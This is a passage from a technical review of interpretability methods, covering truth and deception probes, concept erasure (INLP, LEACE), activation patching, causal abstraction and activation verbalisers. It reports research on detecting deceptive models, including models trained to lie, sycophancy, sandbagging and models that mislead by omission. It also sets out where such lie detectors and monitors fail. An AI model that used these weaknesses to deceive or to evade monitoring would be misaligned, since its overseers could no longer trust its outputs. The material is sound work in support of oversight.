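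A more realistic version of the test inserted the opinion of a character called Alice. The probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. When the prompt described only Alice's general attitude towards a topic, almost half of the probes learned to predict her view on the affected examples.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these methods find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations. That feature may sometimes be knowledge, but the loss gives no reason to expect that it will be. They also expect later unsupervised methods to have trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from a simulated character's beliefs.

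### Truth and the expected answer

Labels cannot distinguish a property from a correlate that matches them on every training example. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which this happens. A prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. With an ally, the true value and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those conversations could be detecting either. With a rival, they are always opposite, so a probe whose AUROC for the true value is *a* must have an AUROC of 1 − *a* for the expected answer.

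Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards in a game until it lied to rivals every time. A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true value was still decodable. The first probe's low score therefore doesn't by itself show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

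The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the different labels may not account for all of the improvement. It may also have been reading a copy of the value from the prompt, which would not be evidence of belief. In another experiment, on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were both perfect on new conversations with allies but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals. Testing only on conversations with allies, the familiar kind, could not have shown which probe would work with rivals.

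von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found the same kind of overlap in published probes. They had three models answer factual questions as ordinary assistants and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. A probe could separate these answers by recognising the instruction to play a character. To prevent this, the researchers also placed both answers after that same instruction.

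In a further test, a correct answer broke an instruction and a wrong one obeyed it. For example, the model had to answer "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets, and the two answers were "(13)" and "[11]". For Llama-3.3-70B, AUROC for correctness was:

| Training data for the probe | Different instructions | Same character instruction | Correct answer disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
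| Honest and deceptive role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" after honest and false answers | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first four probes seem to respond partly to obedience, which usually accompanies honesty in their training data. The last probe is the researchers' own, and its training data included correct answers that disobeyed an order, so its perfect score in the final column is unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 with the flat-earther and similar characters is better evidence, because its training data did not include them.

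These scores depend on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, because a user receives the same false information whatever the reason. A probe that tracks the beliefs of a character the model is playing fails by this standard, but it would succeed for someone who wanted to know what the character believes.

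Removing the known correlates may leave others. On the newer Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect when truth conflicted with obedience, likelihood or a character's private belief, but it scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character instruction. The researchers suspect this is due to correlates they have not identified.

### Choosing among correlated neurons

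Overlap between neurons also complicates claims about where a model keeps information. A sparse probe, usually trained with an L1 penalty (the sum of the absolute weights), uses only a few neurons, but those neurons are not necessarily responsible for the behaviour.

Suppose neurons A and B always have the same activation, and the probe needs a total weight of 1 on them. Weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) fit the data equally well and all have an L1 penalty of 1, so neither the data nor the penalty favours one neuron over the other. If the activations differ slightly, A may match the labels better in one sample by chance, and the probe will tend to keep A and drop B. In another sample it may do the opposite. An L2 penalty adds the squares of the weights, which gives 1, 1 and 0.5, so it favours sharing the weight equally.

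In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier claim that a few neurons are associated with hallucination, the production of false or unsupported content. They asked Gemma 3 4B each question ten times and kept only the questions it always got right or always got wrong. A sparse probe then selected from 348,160 neurons and, using just eight, predicted wrong answers to biomedical questions with an AUROC of 0.974.

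The choice of neurons was much less reliable than the prediction. Across three data sets, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with a neuron the probe had not selected. The researchers also retrained the probes on random resamples of the same data and compared the neurons that pairs of probes selected. The number selected by both, divided by the number selected by at least one, averaged between 0.45 and 0.69, depending on the data set. For comparison, two sets of ten neurons with six in common would score 0.43. When the researchers replaced the L1 penalty with an L2 penalty, the highest-ranked neurons included at most a quarter of those chosen with L1.

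Suppressing nine selected neurons reduced accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%, while suppressing random neurons from the same layers reduced it to 48.2%. Cavus and colleagues consider the effect real but modest and conclude that the neurons belong to larger correlated groups. Four neurons appeared in both the trivia and the biomedical sets, far more than expected by chance, so the selection was not completely arbitrary. However, a small change in the data could still produce quite a different list of "hallucination neurons".

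### Detection when the data change

Someone who only needs a detector may not care which of several correlated neurons a probe uses. Cavus and colleagues trained a probe on web questions that shared no neurons with the biomedical probe, but it still ranked answers to biomedical questions with an AUROC of 0.809.

A detector also needs a threshold, and the probe's threshold did not carry over to biomedical questions. The probe's accuracy on them, averaged over right and wrong answers, was only 54%, even though its ranking of answers had held up. A user would need labelled biomedical answers to correct the threshold.

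In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that probes with an AUROC above 0.96 on clean data became unreliable when the style of the text changed. Training on varied styles restored their average AUROC to between 0.979 and 0.983, even for styles the probes had not seen. This supports treating probes as detectors, at least when the designer knows what kind of change to expect.

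Probes generalize less well when the type of deception changes. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes trained on any of five kinds of truth, including definitions, facts and ethics, worked well on the other four. But their AUROC was about 0.55, close to chance, on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. They did equally badly when the prompt asked for false statements, so that a true statement violated the user's expectations. A probe trained on all these kinds together did well on each of them.

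The paper therefore argues that a failure to transfer does not prove that a model lacks a general truth direction, because the training data may have been too narrow to find it. But the researchers trained the successful probe on examples of every kind of lie they tested it on, and the paper warns that even a broadly trained detector may miss new kinds. Training the target model further can also weaken a detector. Probes trained on factual and other non-ethical truths detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the original Llama-70B, but only 0.62 in the chat version.

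*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) describes a similar gap between what the activations contain and what a probe learns. It trained probes on role-play and tested them on reports about insider trading and on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Restricting a probe to 8–15 high-variance directions in the role-play activations made it almost as good as one trained on the new situation. But the search for those directions used labels from the new situation, so a designer can't do it without examples of the deception to be detected. Choosing directions by the size of the original probe's weights instead did not help.

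A truth probe detects false statements, so it can also miss a model that deceives without making any. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably deceive this way. Falsehood and deception overlap in most training data, but not when a model misleads by leaving something out.

The hardest case for a lie detector is a model whose hidden beliefs came from training rather than a prompt. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested detectors on 13 such models, after checking their written reasoning to confirm that they believed the opposite of what they said. Two activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities had improved with model capability when a prompt told the model to lie, but all three did much worse on the 13 trained models. A language model that read the written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy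 of 0.82, partly because the check had favoured models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

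## Can interventions show that the model uses what a probe finds?

A probe can read information that the model ignores, even if the probe keeps working on new kinds of text with every known correlate controlled. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change the activation and check how the output changes. The obvious direction to change is the one given by the probe's weights, but it can mislead because a good probe may put large weights on parts of the activation that contain nothing about the property.

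### Weights on a channel with no signal

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained the problem for brain recordings. Suppose two electrodes, or channels, measure

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Here s is the brain signal of interest and d is a distractor, such as the heartbeat. A linear decoder multiplies the channels by weights and adds the results:

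w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = w₁s + (w₁ + w₂)d

To recover s exactly, w₁ must be 1 and w₁ + w₂ must be 0, so w₂ is −1. For example, if s = 1 and d = 3, the channel values are 4 and 3, and their difference is 1. The best decoder therefore gives both channels weights of the same size, although the second contains none of the signal and is used only to subtract the heartbeat.

In another of their examples, channel 2 has the same average in both experimental conditions, but its noise is correlated with channel 1's noise. The best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

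Haufe and colleagues correct this by calculating each channel's covariance with the decoder's output, s. If s and d are independent, the covariance is the variance of s for channel 1 (s + d) and 0 for channel 2 (d). The result is proportional to (1, 0), which correctly locates the signal in channel 1. For a yes-or-no property, replacing the decoder's output with the label gives the difference of means. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that the same problem affects common methods for explaining machine learning models.

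The corrected direction shows where the signal is, but not what a network does with it. If the next layer computes x₁ − x₂, changing x₂ changes the result, even though x₂ contains none of the signal. If the next layer ignores both channels, changing them has no effect. The recorded activations would be the same in both networks, so only an intervention can distinguish the two.

### Amnesic probing

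Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing a property from the activations and measuring how the model's predictions change. They removed it by iterative nullspace projection, or INLP:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Remove the part of every activation that lies along the probe's direction.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until a probe does barely better than always guessing the most common class.

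For a direction w of length 1, the second step is

h′ = h − (w·h)w

If h = (3, 1) and w = (0.8, 0.6), then w·h = 3 and h′ = (0.6, −0.8), which extends 0 along w.

Removing anything from an activation may damage a model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. They applied both procedures to the last layer of BERT, which then had to predict each word of a text with the words visible. Its accuracy before any removal was 94%.

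| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
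| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe identified the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing this information slightly improved BERT's predictions. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and a property's importance for word prediction was below 0.1 in absolute value.

Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The properties also fall in exactly the same order by damage as by number of directions removed, so the table can't be used to rank them by importance. For this reason, Elazar and colleagues don't rank them.

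The result for dependencies is weak even on its own. BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions lowers accuracy by 82 points, compared with 87 points for removing the directions that encode dependencies. When the researchers hid the words that BERT had to predict, both removals left an accuracy of 4.67%.

The evidence for part of speech is better because the errors were the expected kind. With the words hidden, removing the 12 tags cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, while random removal cut it only to 73%. Removing the tags reduced accuracy on nouns less, from 43% to 34%. BERT also began to replace grammatical words with unsuitable ones, such as "rotate" for "and".

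To check whether removing a property had also damaged unrelated information, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its final step. Word accuracy rose to 97% for the 12 tags but only to 74% for dependencies, so removing dependencies had destroyed other information. A full recovery is less conclusive, since the retrained step may have learned to compensate for such losses.

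### What linear erasure removes

The two-channel example shows how INLP can cause unrelated damage. The best decoder's direction is (1, −1). Removing it from the reading (4, 3) gives (3.5, 3.5), which is d + s/2 in both channels. Half of the signal remains in the first channel, and the second channel, which contained none of it, now contains half as well. If another probe can still predict s, INLP also removes the direction (1, 1), which leaves (0, 0) and removes both the signal and the distractor.

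*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that makes the smallest average change to the representations that prevents any linear classifier from predicting the property. In the two-channel case, the method decodes s as x₁ − x₂ and subtracts it only from the channel that contains s. The reading (4, 3) becomes (3, 3), which removes the signal without changing the distractor.

LEACE makes the average activation the same for every class. A linear probe's average score for a class equals its score for that class's average activation, so every class then gets the same average score. The paper proves that equal average activations are necessary and sufficient to prevent a linear classifier from achieving a lower loss than a constant guess, for the usual kinds of training loss. The guarantee covers only the data used to fit the eraser.

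LEACE also leaves nonlinear information untouched. Suppose an activation is a single number that is 0 for every false statement and −1 or 1, equally often, for true ones. Both classes average 0, so LEACE would change nothing, but squaring the number would separate them perfectly. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that a classifier using squared terms can recover information after LEACE in a vision model. A transformer's feed-forward networks are also nonlinear, so they might use information that a linear probe can no longer find.

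*LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech test on BERT. Its method removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, but LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. A researcher using only INLP could therefore have named the wrong layer as the most important.

Because LEACE changes so little, researchers can apply it at every layer of a model. The paper did this to measure how much language models depend on part of speech. The scores are in bits per byte of text, and lower means better prediction:

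| Change to the model | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-30B | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random directions erased | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Part of speech erased with LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| Part of speech erased with SAL, an older method | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.69 |

The paper takes the gap between LEACE and random erasure as strong evidence that these models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. But the size of the effect depends on the method. For LLaMA-7B, the increase is about two and a half times as large with SAL as with LEACE.

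Even LEACE may overstate the effect. A program that predicts tokens only from how common they are would score 2.66 on the Pythia text, better than Pythia-12B after the erasure. Losing part-of-speech information should not make a model worse than that program, so some of the damage probably comes from activations unlike any that occurred in training.

### Erasing a property damages its correlates

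INLP relies on a probe to identify the property. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that a probe can pick up a correlated property even when the intended property alone is enough for perfect accuracy.

Suppose an activation has two entries. The first records whether a sentence contains a negation, and the second records the answer to the model's task. Two sentences with a negation have activations (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two without one have (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first entry is enough to separate the two groups. Many probes look for the direction with the widest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. The first entry alone gives a margin of 1. Giving both entries equal weight increases the margin to 1.41, because the task entry agrees with the label in the two examples that were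 nearest the boundary.

INLP would then remove the direction (1, 1), turning the activation (1, 1) into (0, 0) and (3, −1) into (2, −2). A classifier that reads only the second entry, and so never used negation, can no longer classify the first example. The second example still contains information about negation.

Kumar and colleagues found the same failure in a real model. They trained RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, using data in which negation never varied, so the classifier had no reason to use it. They then used INLP to remove negation, with probes trained on data where negation and contradiction were correlated. The classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance at every level of correlation they tested, but not when the two were uncorrelated.

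Amnesic probing would have led a researcher to conclude wrongly that this classifier used negation. The control with random directions would probably not have revealed the mistake, since few random directions match the ones a classifier needs. How much damage INLP does depends on when the researcher stops it, but stopping early can leave the classifier more dependent on the property being removed. This happened after several rounds on an artificial data set where the property was sentence length.

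A better eraser does not remove the overlap. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a limit that applies to any method, including LEACE. Consider again the 1,000 statements in which 90% of those containing "not" are false, compared with 10% of the others. Suppose an edit makes the average activation independent of "not" among the true statements, and also among the false ones. Let m(false) and m(true) be the averages that remain. The average for all statements with "not", minus the average for all statements without it, is then

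(0.9 − 0.1) × (m(false) − m(true))

This is 0 only if true and false statements have the same average activation. An edit that hides "not" from linear probes across the whole data set must therefore either destroy the linear signal for truth or leave "not" readable among statements of the same truth value. The conflict disappears if "not" is equally common in true and false statements.

He and colleagues tested image models, not language models, using 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces. Information about the erased attribute remained within classes in all four models. The proof concerns averages of vectors, so it also applies to a language model's activations.

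### Complete edits and selective edits

An ideal edit would change everything a model encodes about one property and nothing else. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured how close existing methods come to this. They tested the methods on BERT, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door" with the verb hidden. BERT should choose "locks" because the subject, "boy", is singular, whether the other noun is "key" or "keys".

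They checked each edit with new probes, trained on separate data in which the numbers of the two nouns were independent. Completeness measures how fully the edit achieved its aim. If an edit is meant to turn a singular subject into a plural one, and the new probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. If an edit is meant to remove the subject's number, the probe should give both answers a probability of 0.5. If it gives 0.8 and 0.2 instead, completeness is 0.4. Selectivity measures how little the edit changes what another probe predicts about the number of "keys". Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity.

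For the last layer, each method's most reliable setting gave these scores:

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removes the subject's number | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the subject's number | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Reverses it, using linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Reverses it, using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

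Canby and colleagues found that strengthening an edit eventually made it less selective, whichever method they used. Nonlinear edits were more reliable in layers 1 to 9, while AlterRep was more reliable in layers 10 to 12.

AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but moves the activation across each probe's boundary instead of onto it. Canby and colleagues suggest that AlterRep scores higher because real sentences can produce the kind of activation it aims for. An activation changed from singular to plural corresponds to a sentence about "the boys", but no English sentence has a subject without a number. The new probes were therefore not trained on activations like the ones INLP produces, and their outputs may be poor evidence of what such activations contain. If so, INLP's low completeness is partly an artefact of the measurement.

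The scores are also limited because they come from probes, which can themselves respond to correlates. The researchers reduced this risk by making the two nouns' grammatical numbers independent, but they checked only one unrelated property. An edit that does not change the number of "keys" might still damage many other properties.

### Changing the sentence instead

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by editing the text. Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, wrote a program that changes the gender or number of one noun in a real Spanish sentence, along with the words that must agree with it. For example, "El programador talentoso escribió el código" ("the talented programmer wrote the code") becomes "La programadora talentosa escribió el código". The only change in meaning is that the programmer is now a woman.

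Because the sentences in each pair differ only in gender, any difference between their activations comes from the change in gender. Averaging this difference over many pairs gives the causal effect of gender on the activation. The pairs also break correlations found in ordinary text. For example, a woman gives birth to six babies in one sentence and a man does in its partner, so a probe can no longer predict gender from the mention of birth.

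Probes predicted gender from activations for whole sentences with over 90% accuracy on the original data, but only about 60% after the researchers added the altered sentences. Much of the original accuracy therefore came from information correlated with gender.

The pairs can also reveal effects on a model's output. RoBERTa was much more likely to predict "hermosa" ("beautiful") for feminine nouns and "racional" ("rational") for masculine ones. This shows that grammatical gender in the text influences the prediction, but it does not show which activations are responsible.

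Such pairs exist only for properties that a writer can change without changing anything else. In Spanish, "puente" ("bridge") is always masculine, so a writer can't change its gender without changing the noun. Truth is also hard to change alone, because making a statement false usually changes what it says.

### A direction that works only when patched

Activation patching also uses values from real inputs. Some researchers patch an activation along only one direction, which they find by searching for one that has the desired effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this search can find a direction the model does not normally use.

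A network with three hidden values is enough to produce the problem. For an input x, let the hidden values and the output be

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The network copies x to the output through h₃. The first value, h₁, varies with x but has no effect on the output. The second, h₂, would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0.

Suppose we now patch from x = 3 into x = 1 along the direction v = (0.71, 0.71, 0). The original hidden values are (1, 0, 1), which give an output of 1, and the source values are (3, 0, 3). Their projections onto v are 0.71 and 2.12. Raising the first to match the second means adding 1.41v, or (1, 1, 0), which gives (2, 1, 1). The output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as for x = 3.

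The patch moved information from h₁, which has no effect on the output, into h₂, which carries none in normal runs. It did not change h₃, which the network uses to produce its output in every normal run. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone would do nothing. A researcher who saw the patch change the output could wrongly conclude that the network stores x along v and uses it there. Makelov and colleagues reported directions like v in GPT-2 models, in a task that requires choosing the right name to complete a sentence and in another that requires recalling facts.

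Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The reply weakens the claim that a direction is suspect whenever part of it has no effect on later layers. It does not affect the arithmetic above, where the patch succeeds without changing the path the network uses. One warning sign is a patched value that ordinary inputs don't produce, which a researcher can check for by comparing the two. In the example above, h₂ = 1 never occurs in a normal run.

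### Mappings that fit any explanation

Causal abstraction requires more than one successful patch, because the network must respond to many swaps as a simple causal model predicts. But the researcher chooses how to map the simple model's variables to the network's activations, and the definition does not require that mapping to be simple. Sutter and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm for its task if the mapping is unrestricted.

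A network that adds a, b and c might compute a + b first or b + c first. If every input produces a different activation, a sufficiently complicated mapping can identify the input from the activation, as a lookup table would. It can then calculate a + b and label the activation with the result. When the researcher changes that label to 9 and c is 3, the mapping selects an activation from which the later layers will output 12. The swap succeeds even if the network never computes a + b, because the mapping computes it. The same procedure succeeds for b + c, so the test cannot show which sum the network computes first.

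Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings on language models with random parameters. The mappings reached 100% agreement on a task the models could not perform. Linear mappings are much less able to do this, but using only linear mappings assumes that the network encodes its variables linearly. If that assumption is wrong, the test may reject a correct hypothesis.

Simple mappings do not always lead to a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. The networks computed logical functions such as exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute this as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". The study found that several algorithms could match the same network, that one algorithm could match several parts of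 it, and that different subsets of its connections could reproduce its behaviour.

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether it matters that several explanations can pass the same tests. Any of them may be enough for someone who only wants to predict or control a network, but someone who claims to have found the algorithm the network runs needs a reason to prefer it to the others.

### Reading a success and a failure

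If an edit changes the model's output much more than a comparable control does, the output depends on something the edit changed, at least for the inputs tested. To identify it, the researcher also needs evidence that the edit changed little else. AlterRep almost always made BERT choose the wrong verb, as expected if BERT uses the subject's number. But it also disturbed what BERT encoded about the other noun, so the result alone does not prove that the subject's number was responsible.

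An intervention that produces a specific predicted answer is better evidence than one that only lowers accuracy, because many kinds of damage lower accuracy but few lead to one particular new answer. For example, when Lindsey and colleagues replaced "Texas" features with "California" features, Claude answered "Sacramento". Even so, such a result does not guarantee that the model normally reaches its answers the same way, since the patch in the three-value network also produced exactly the predicted output.

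If removing information has no effect, this suggests only that the model did not need it at that layer for those inputs. Removing information about phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer did not reduce accuracy, but Elazar and colleagues suspected that BERT had already used it earlier. With the words hidden, removing it from middle layers did reduce accuracy, although the effect was small for the start of a phrase.

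An edit can also fail because later layers recover the information it removed. With the words visible to the model, Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 part-of-speech tags from each of BERT's first seven layers in turn. New probes trained on the layers above were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than normal. If such an edit leaves the output unchanged, the model may not use part of speech, or it may have recovered it from information that the linear edit left behind.

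## Do trained explainers read the model or reconstruct its prompt?

A trained explainer can answer correctly without detecting anything the target model computed. For example, it can recover a country's name from the activations and supply the currency from its own training.

A verbaliser can recover the prompt from the activations (text inversion) and then answer from knowledge it shares with the target model. It usually starts as a copy of that model, so it has learned the same facts and would draw much the same conclusions from the same prompt.

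### A baseline that reads only the prompt

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) checked whether the usual benchmarks can detect this problem. They took six sets of questions from earlier work on verbalisers and used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as both target model and verbaliser. As a baseline, they gave the same model the prompt and the question as ordinary text, with no activations. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared within 20 tokens.

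| Question | LatentQA verbaliser | Patchscopes | Prompt text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Position an athlete plays | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

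With Mistral's Ministral-8B, the baseline scored highest, at 0.68, compared with 0.61 for the trained verbaliser and 0.27 for Patchscopes.

The verbaliser may have used information from the target model's activations despite the tie on Llama. If both models have learned that the United States uses the dollar, the verbaliser gives the same answer whether it reads the fact from an activation or recalls it. But a benchmark on which a model without activations does equally well cannot be evidence of privileged information. The verbaliser did better on the two sets about athletes. Part of that lead may come from the scoring rule, because the verbaliser was trained to answer briefly and an ordinary chat model can generate 20 tokens before it gets to the answer.

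The baseline was given the prompt, whereas a verbaliser would first have to recover it from the activations. To test whether this is possible, Li and colleagues trained another copy of Llama on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct input text from activations. They then gave the reconstructed text and the question, but no activations, to an ordinary Llama. This Llama scored higher than the verbaliser on currencies (0.82) and foods (0.59), about the same on products and stars, and lower on the two sets about athletes.

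Text inversion is therefore enough to explain most of the verbaliser's score, although this doesn't establish that the verbaliser works that way. Inversion is much harder from one token's activation than from a whole prompt's, so a verbaliser that receives activations for every token has more opportunity to recover the prompt. When the researchers reconstructed the text from a single token's activation, answers based on that text were right only 5% to 49% of the time, depending on the questions.

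### Facts about invented people

To give the target model knowledge that the verbaliser lacked, Li and colleagues invented people, each with a home country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and type of music. They fine-tuned the target model, but not the verbaliser, on biographies of these people and interviews with them.

The LatentQA verbaliser seems to have guessed people's attributes from their names rather than read the target model's new knowledge. In a version where the attributes fitted the names, as when a person with a Japanese name comes from Japan, it named the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for the baseline that read only text. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people before fine-tuning, the verbaliser's accuracy dropped to 3%, and its answers matched the original attributes more often than the shuffled ones that the target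 model had learned. In a version where both the names and the attributes were made up, every method scored 0 on every attribute.

The researchers then fine-tuned the verbaliser on the made-up facts as well. Averaged over the six attributes, its accuracy rose to 24%, and Patchscopes' accuracy rose to 35%. When they used activations from a target model that had never learned about these people, the averages were 27% and 37%. The scores were no lower when the target model didn't know the facts, so the answers probably came from the verbaliser, and partly from guessing, since each attribute had at most ten possible values.

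However, a linear probe trained directly on the activations of the target model that knew the facts averaged only 25%, so those activations may have held little information about the attributes for a verbaliser to report. The experiment shows that a fluent, correct answer can come entirely from the verbaliser, but it is less informative about how well verbalisers work when the activations do contain the answer.

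### Vague answers and better training

Much of the training for Activation Oracles directly rewards text inversion, because the verbaliser has to write out the tokens around an activation. In early 2026, Jakkli and colleagues tried the released versions on safety-related tasks, and a language model judge rated 49.4% of the answers as vague or generic. An answer containing only the information that the target model is working on a mathematical problem may be true, but it is of little use.

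Their clearest test for text inversion used pairs of passages with identical words but different histories. In one case the target model had received a complete problem, and in the other a problem with a necessary figure left out. The verbaliser gave both passages the same classification in 53 of 54 pairs. This result is expected if the verbaliser reads only the words, but the target model may also have failed to notice that anything was missing.

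Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to fix these problems in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They suspected that LatentQA encourages guessing, because it asks for details of an instruction that may not be in the activations. To replace it, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a target model's chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. They also used text written by the target model instead of web pages, read activations from five layers at once, and gave the added activations more weight.

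On their benchmark, where guessing scores 0, these changes together raised the score from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310. The score for avoiding hallucination rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, and the score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low. The new verbaliser also improved on a test that feeds in the same tokens from different contexts, much as Jakkli and colleagues did. Bauer and colleagues nonetheless call the gains in capability marginal and say the verbaliser still hallucinates frequently.

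They dispute one of the earlier negative results. The released verbaliser tends to answer "No" whatever the question, which gives an accuracy of 50% at detecting sycophancy. When they compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", the AUROC was 0.83. But Jakkli and colleagues had also calculated an AUROC and got 0.60 on their own examples, so the bias towards "No" doesn't explain the whole disagreement.

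Bauer and colleagues also found that verbalisers trained on particular tasks matched linear probes but never significantly beat them. They trained another version that received the preceding text instead of activations, and it performed about as well. They ran this comparison early in the project and do not regard it as strong evidence. If this result held up, a verbaliser could still show what a particular activation contains, but it would be no better for monitoring than a model that reads the transcript.

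### Secret words

The best evidence against these doubts comes from testing explainers on facts that exist only in the target model's weights. Karvonen and colleagues tested Activation Oracles on models trained to give hints about a word without stating it. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) extended this test in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* to four verbalisers, with 6,000 trials each. They used 20 copies of each target model, each with a different secret word, and recorded activations from the last ten tokens of a prompt such as "Hint me", before the model had written any hint.

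All 20 copies received the same prompts, so recovering the text cannot identify the word. The verbaliser's own knowledge doesn't help either, because without activations its input would be identical for all 20 words, and it could be right at most 5% of the time.

| Target model | Right when writing an answer | Right when choosing among the 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 53.3% |
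| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 59.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 55.0% |

These results rule out both text inversion and shared knowledge as explanations. They may also be easier to achieve than those Li and colleagues looked for. The secrets are ordinary words such as "blue", and training tied each target model to only one of them. That probably leaves a stronger trace than one of many facts about an invented person.

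The gap between the two columns shows that the verbaliser can pick up information that is missing from its written answer. Nearly all the wrong answers named none of the 20 words. The verbaliser often wrote "secret" or "password" instead, apparently taking the word from the question. When Torrielli and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to the 20 candidates on those same trials, the right word ranked highest in a third to a half of them. An auditor looking for an unknown motive has no list of candidates, so the left-hand column is closer to what they could expect.

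The verbalisers' stated confidence doesn't help identify right answers. When asked for a number from 0 to 100, the verbaliser for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time. Across the four verbalisers, the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones by this number was between 0.40 and 0.53. Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer came up worked better, with an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.89.

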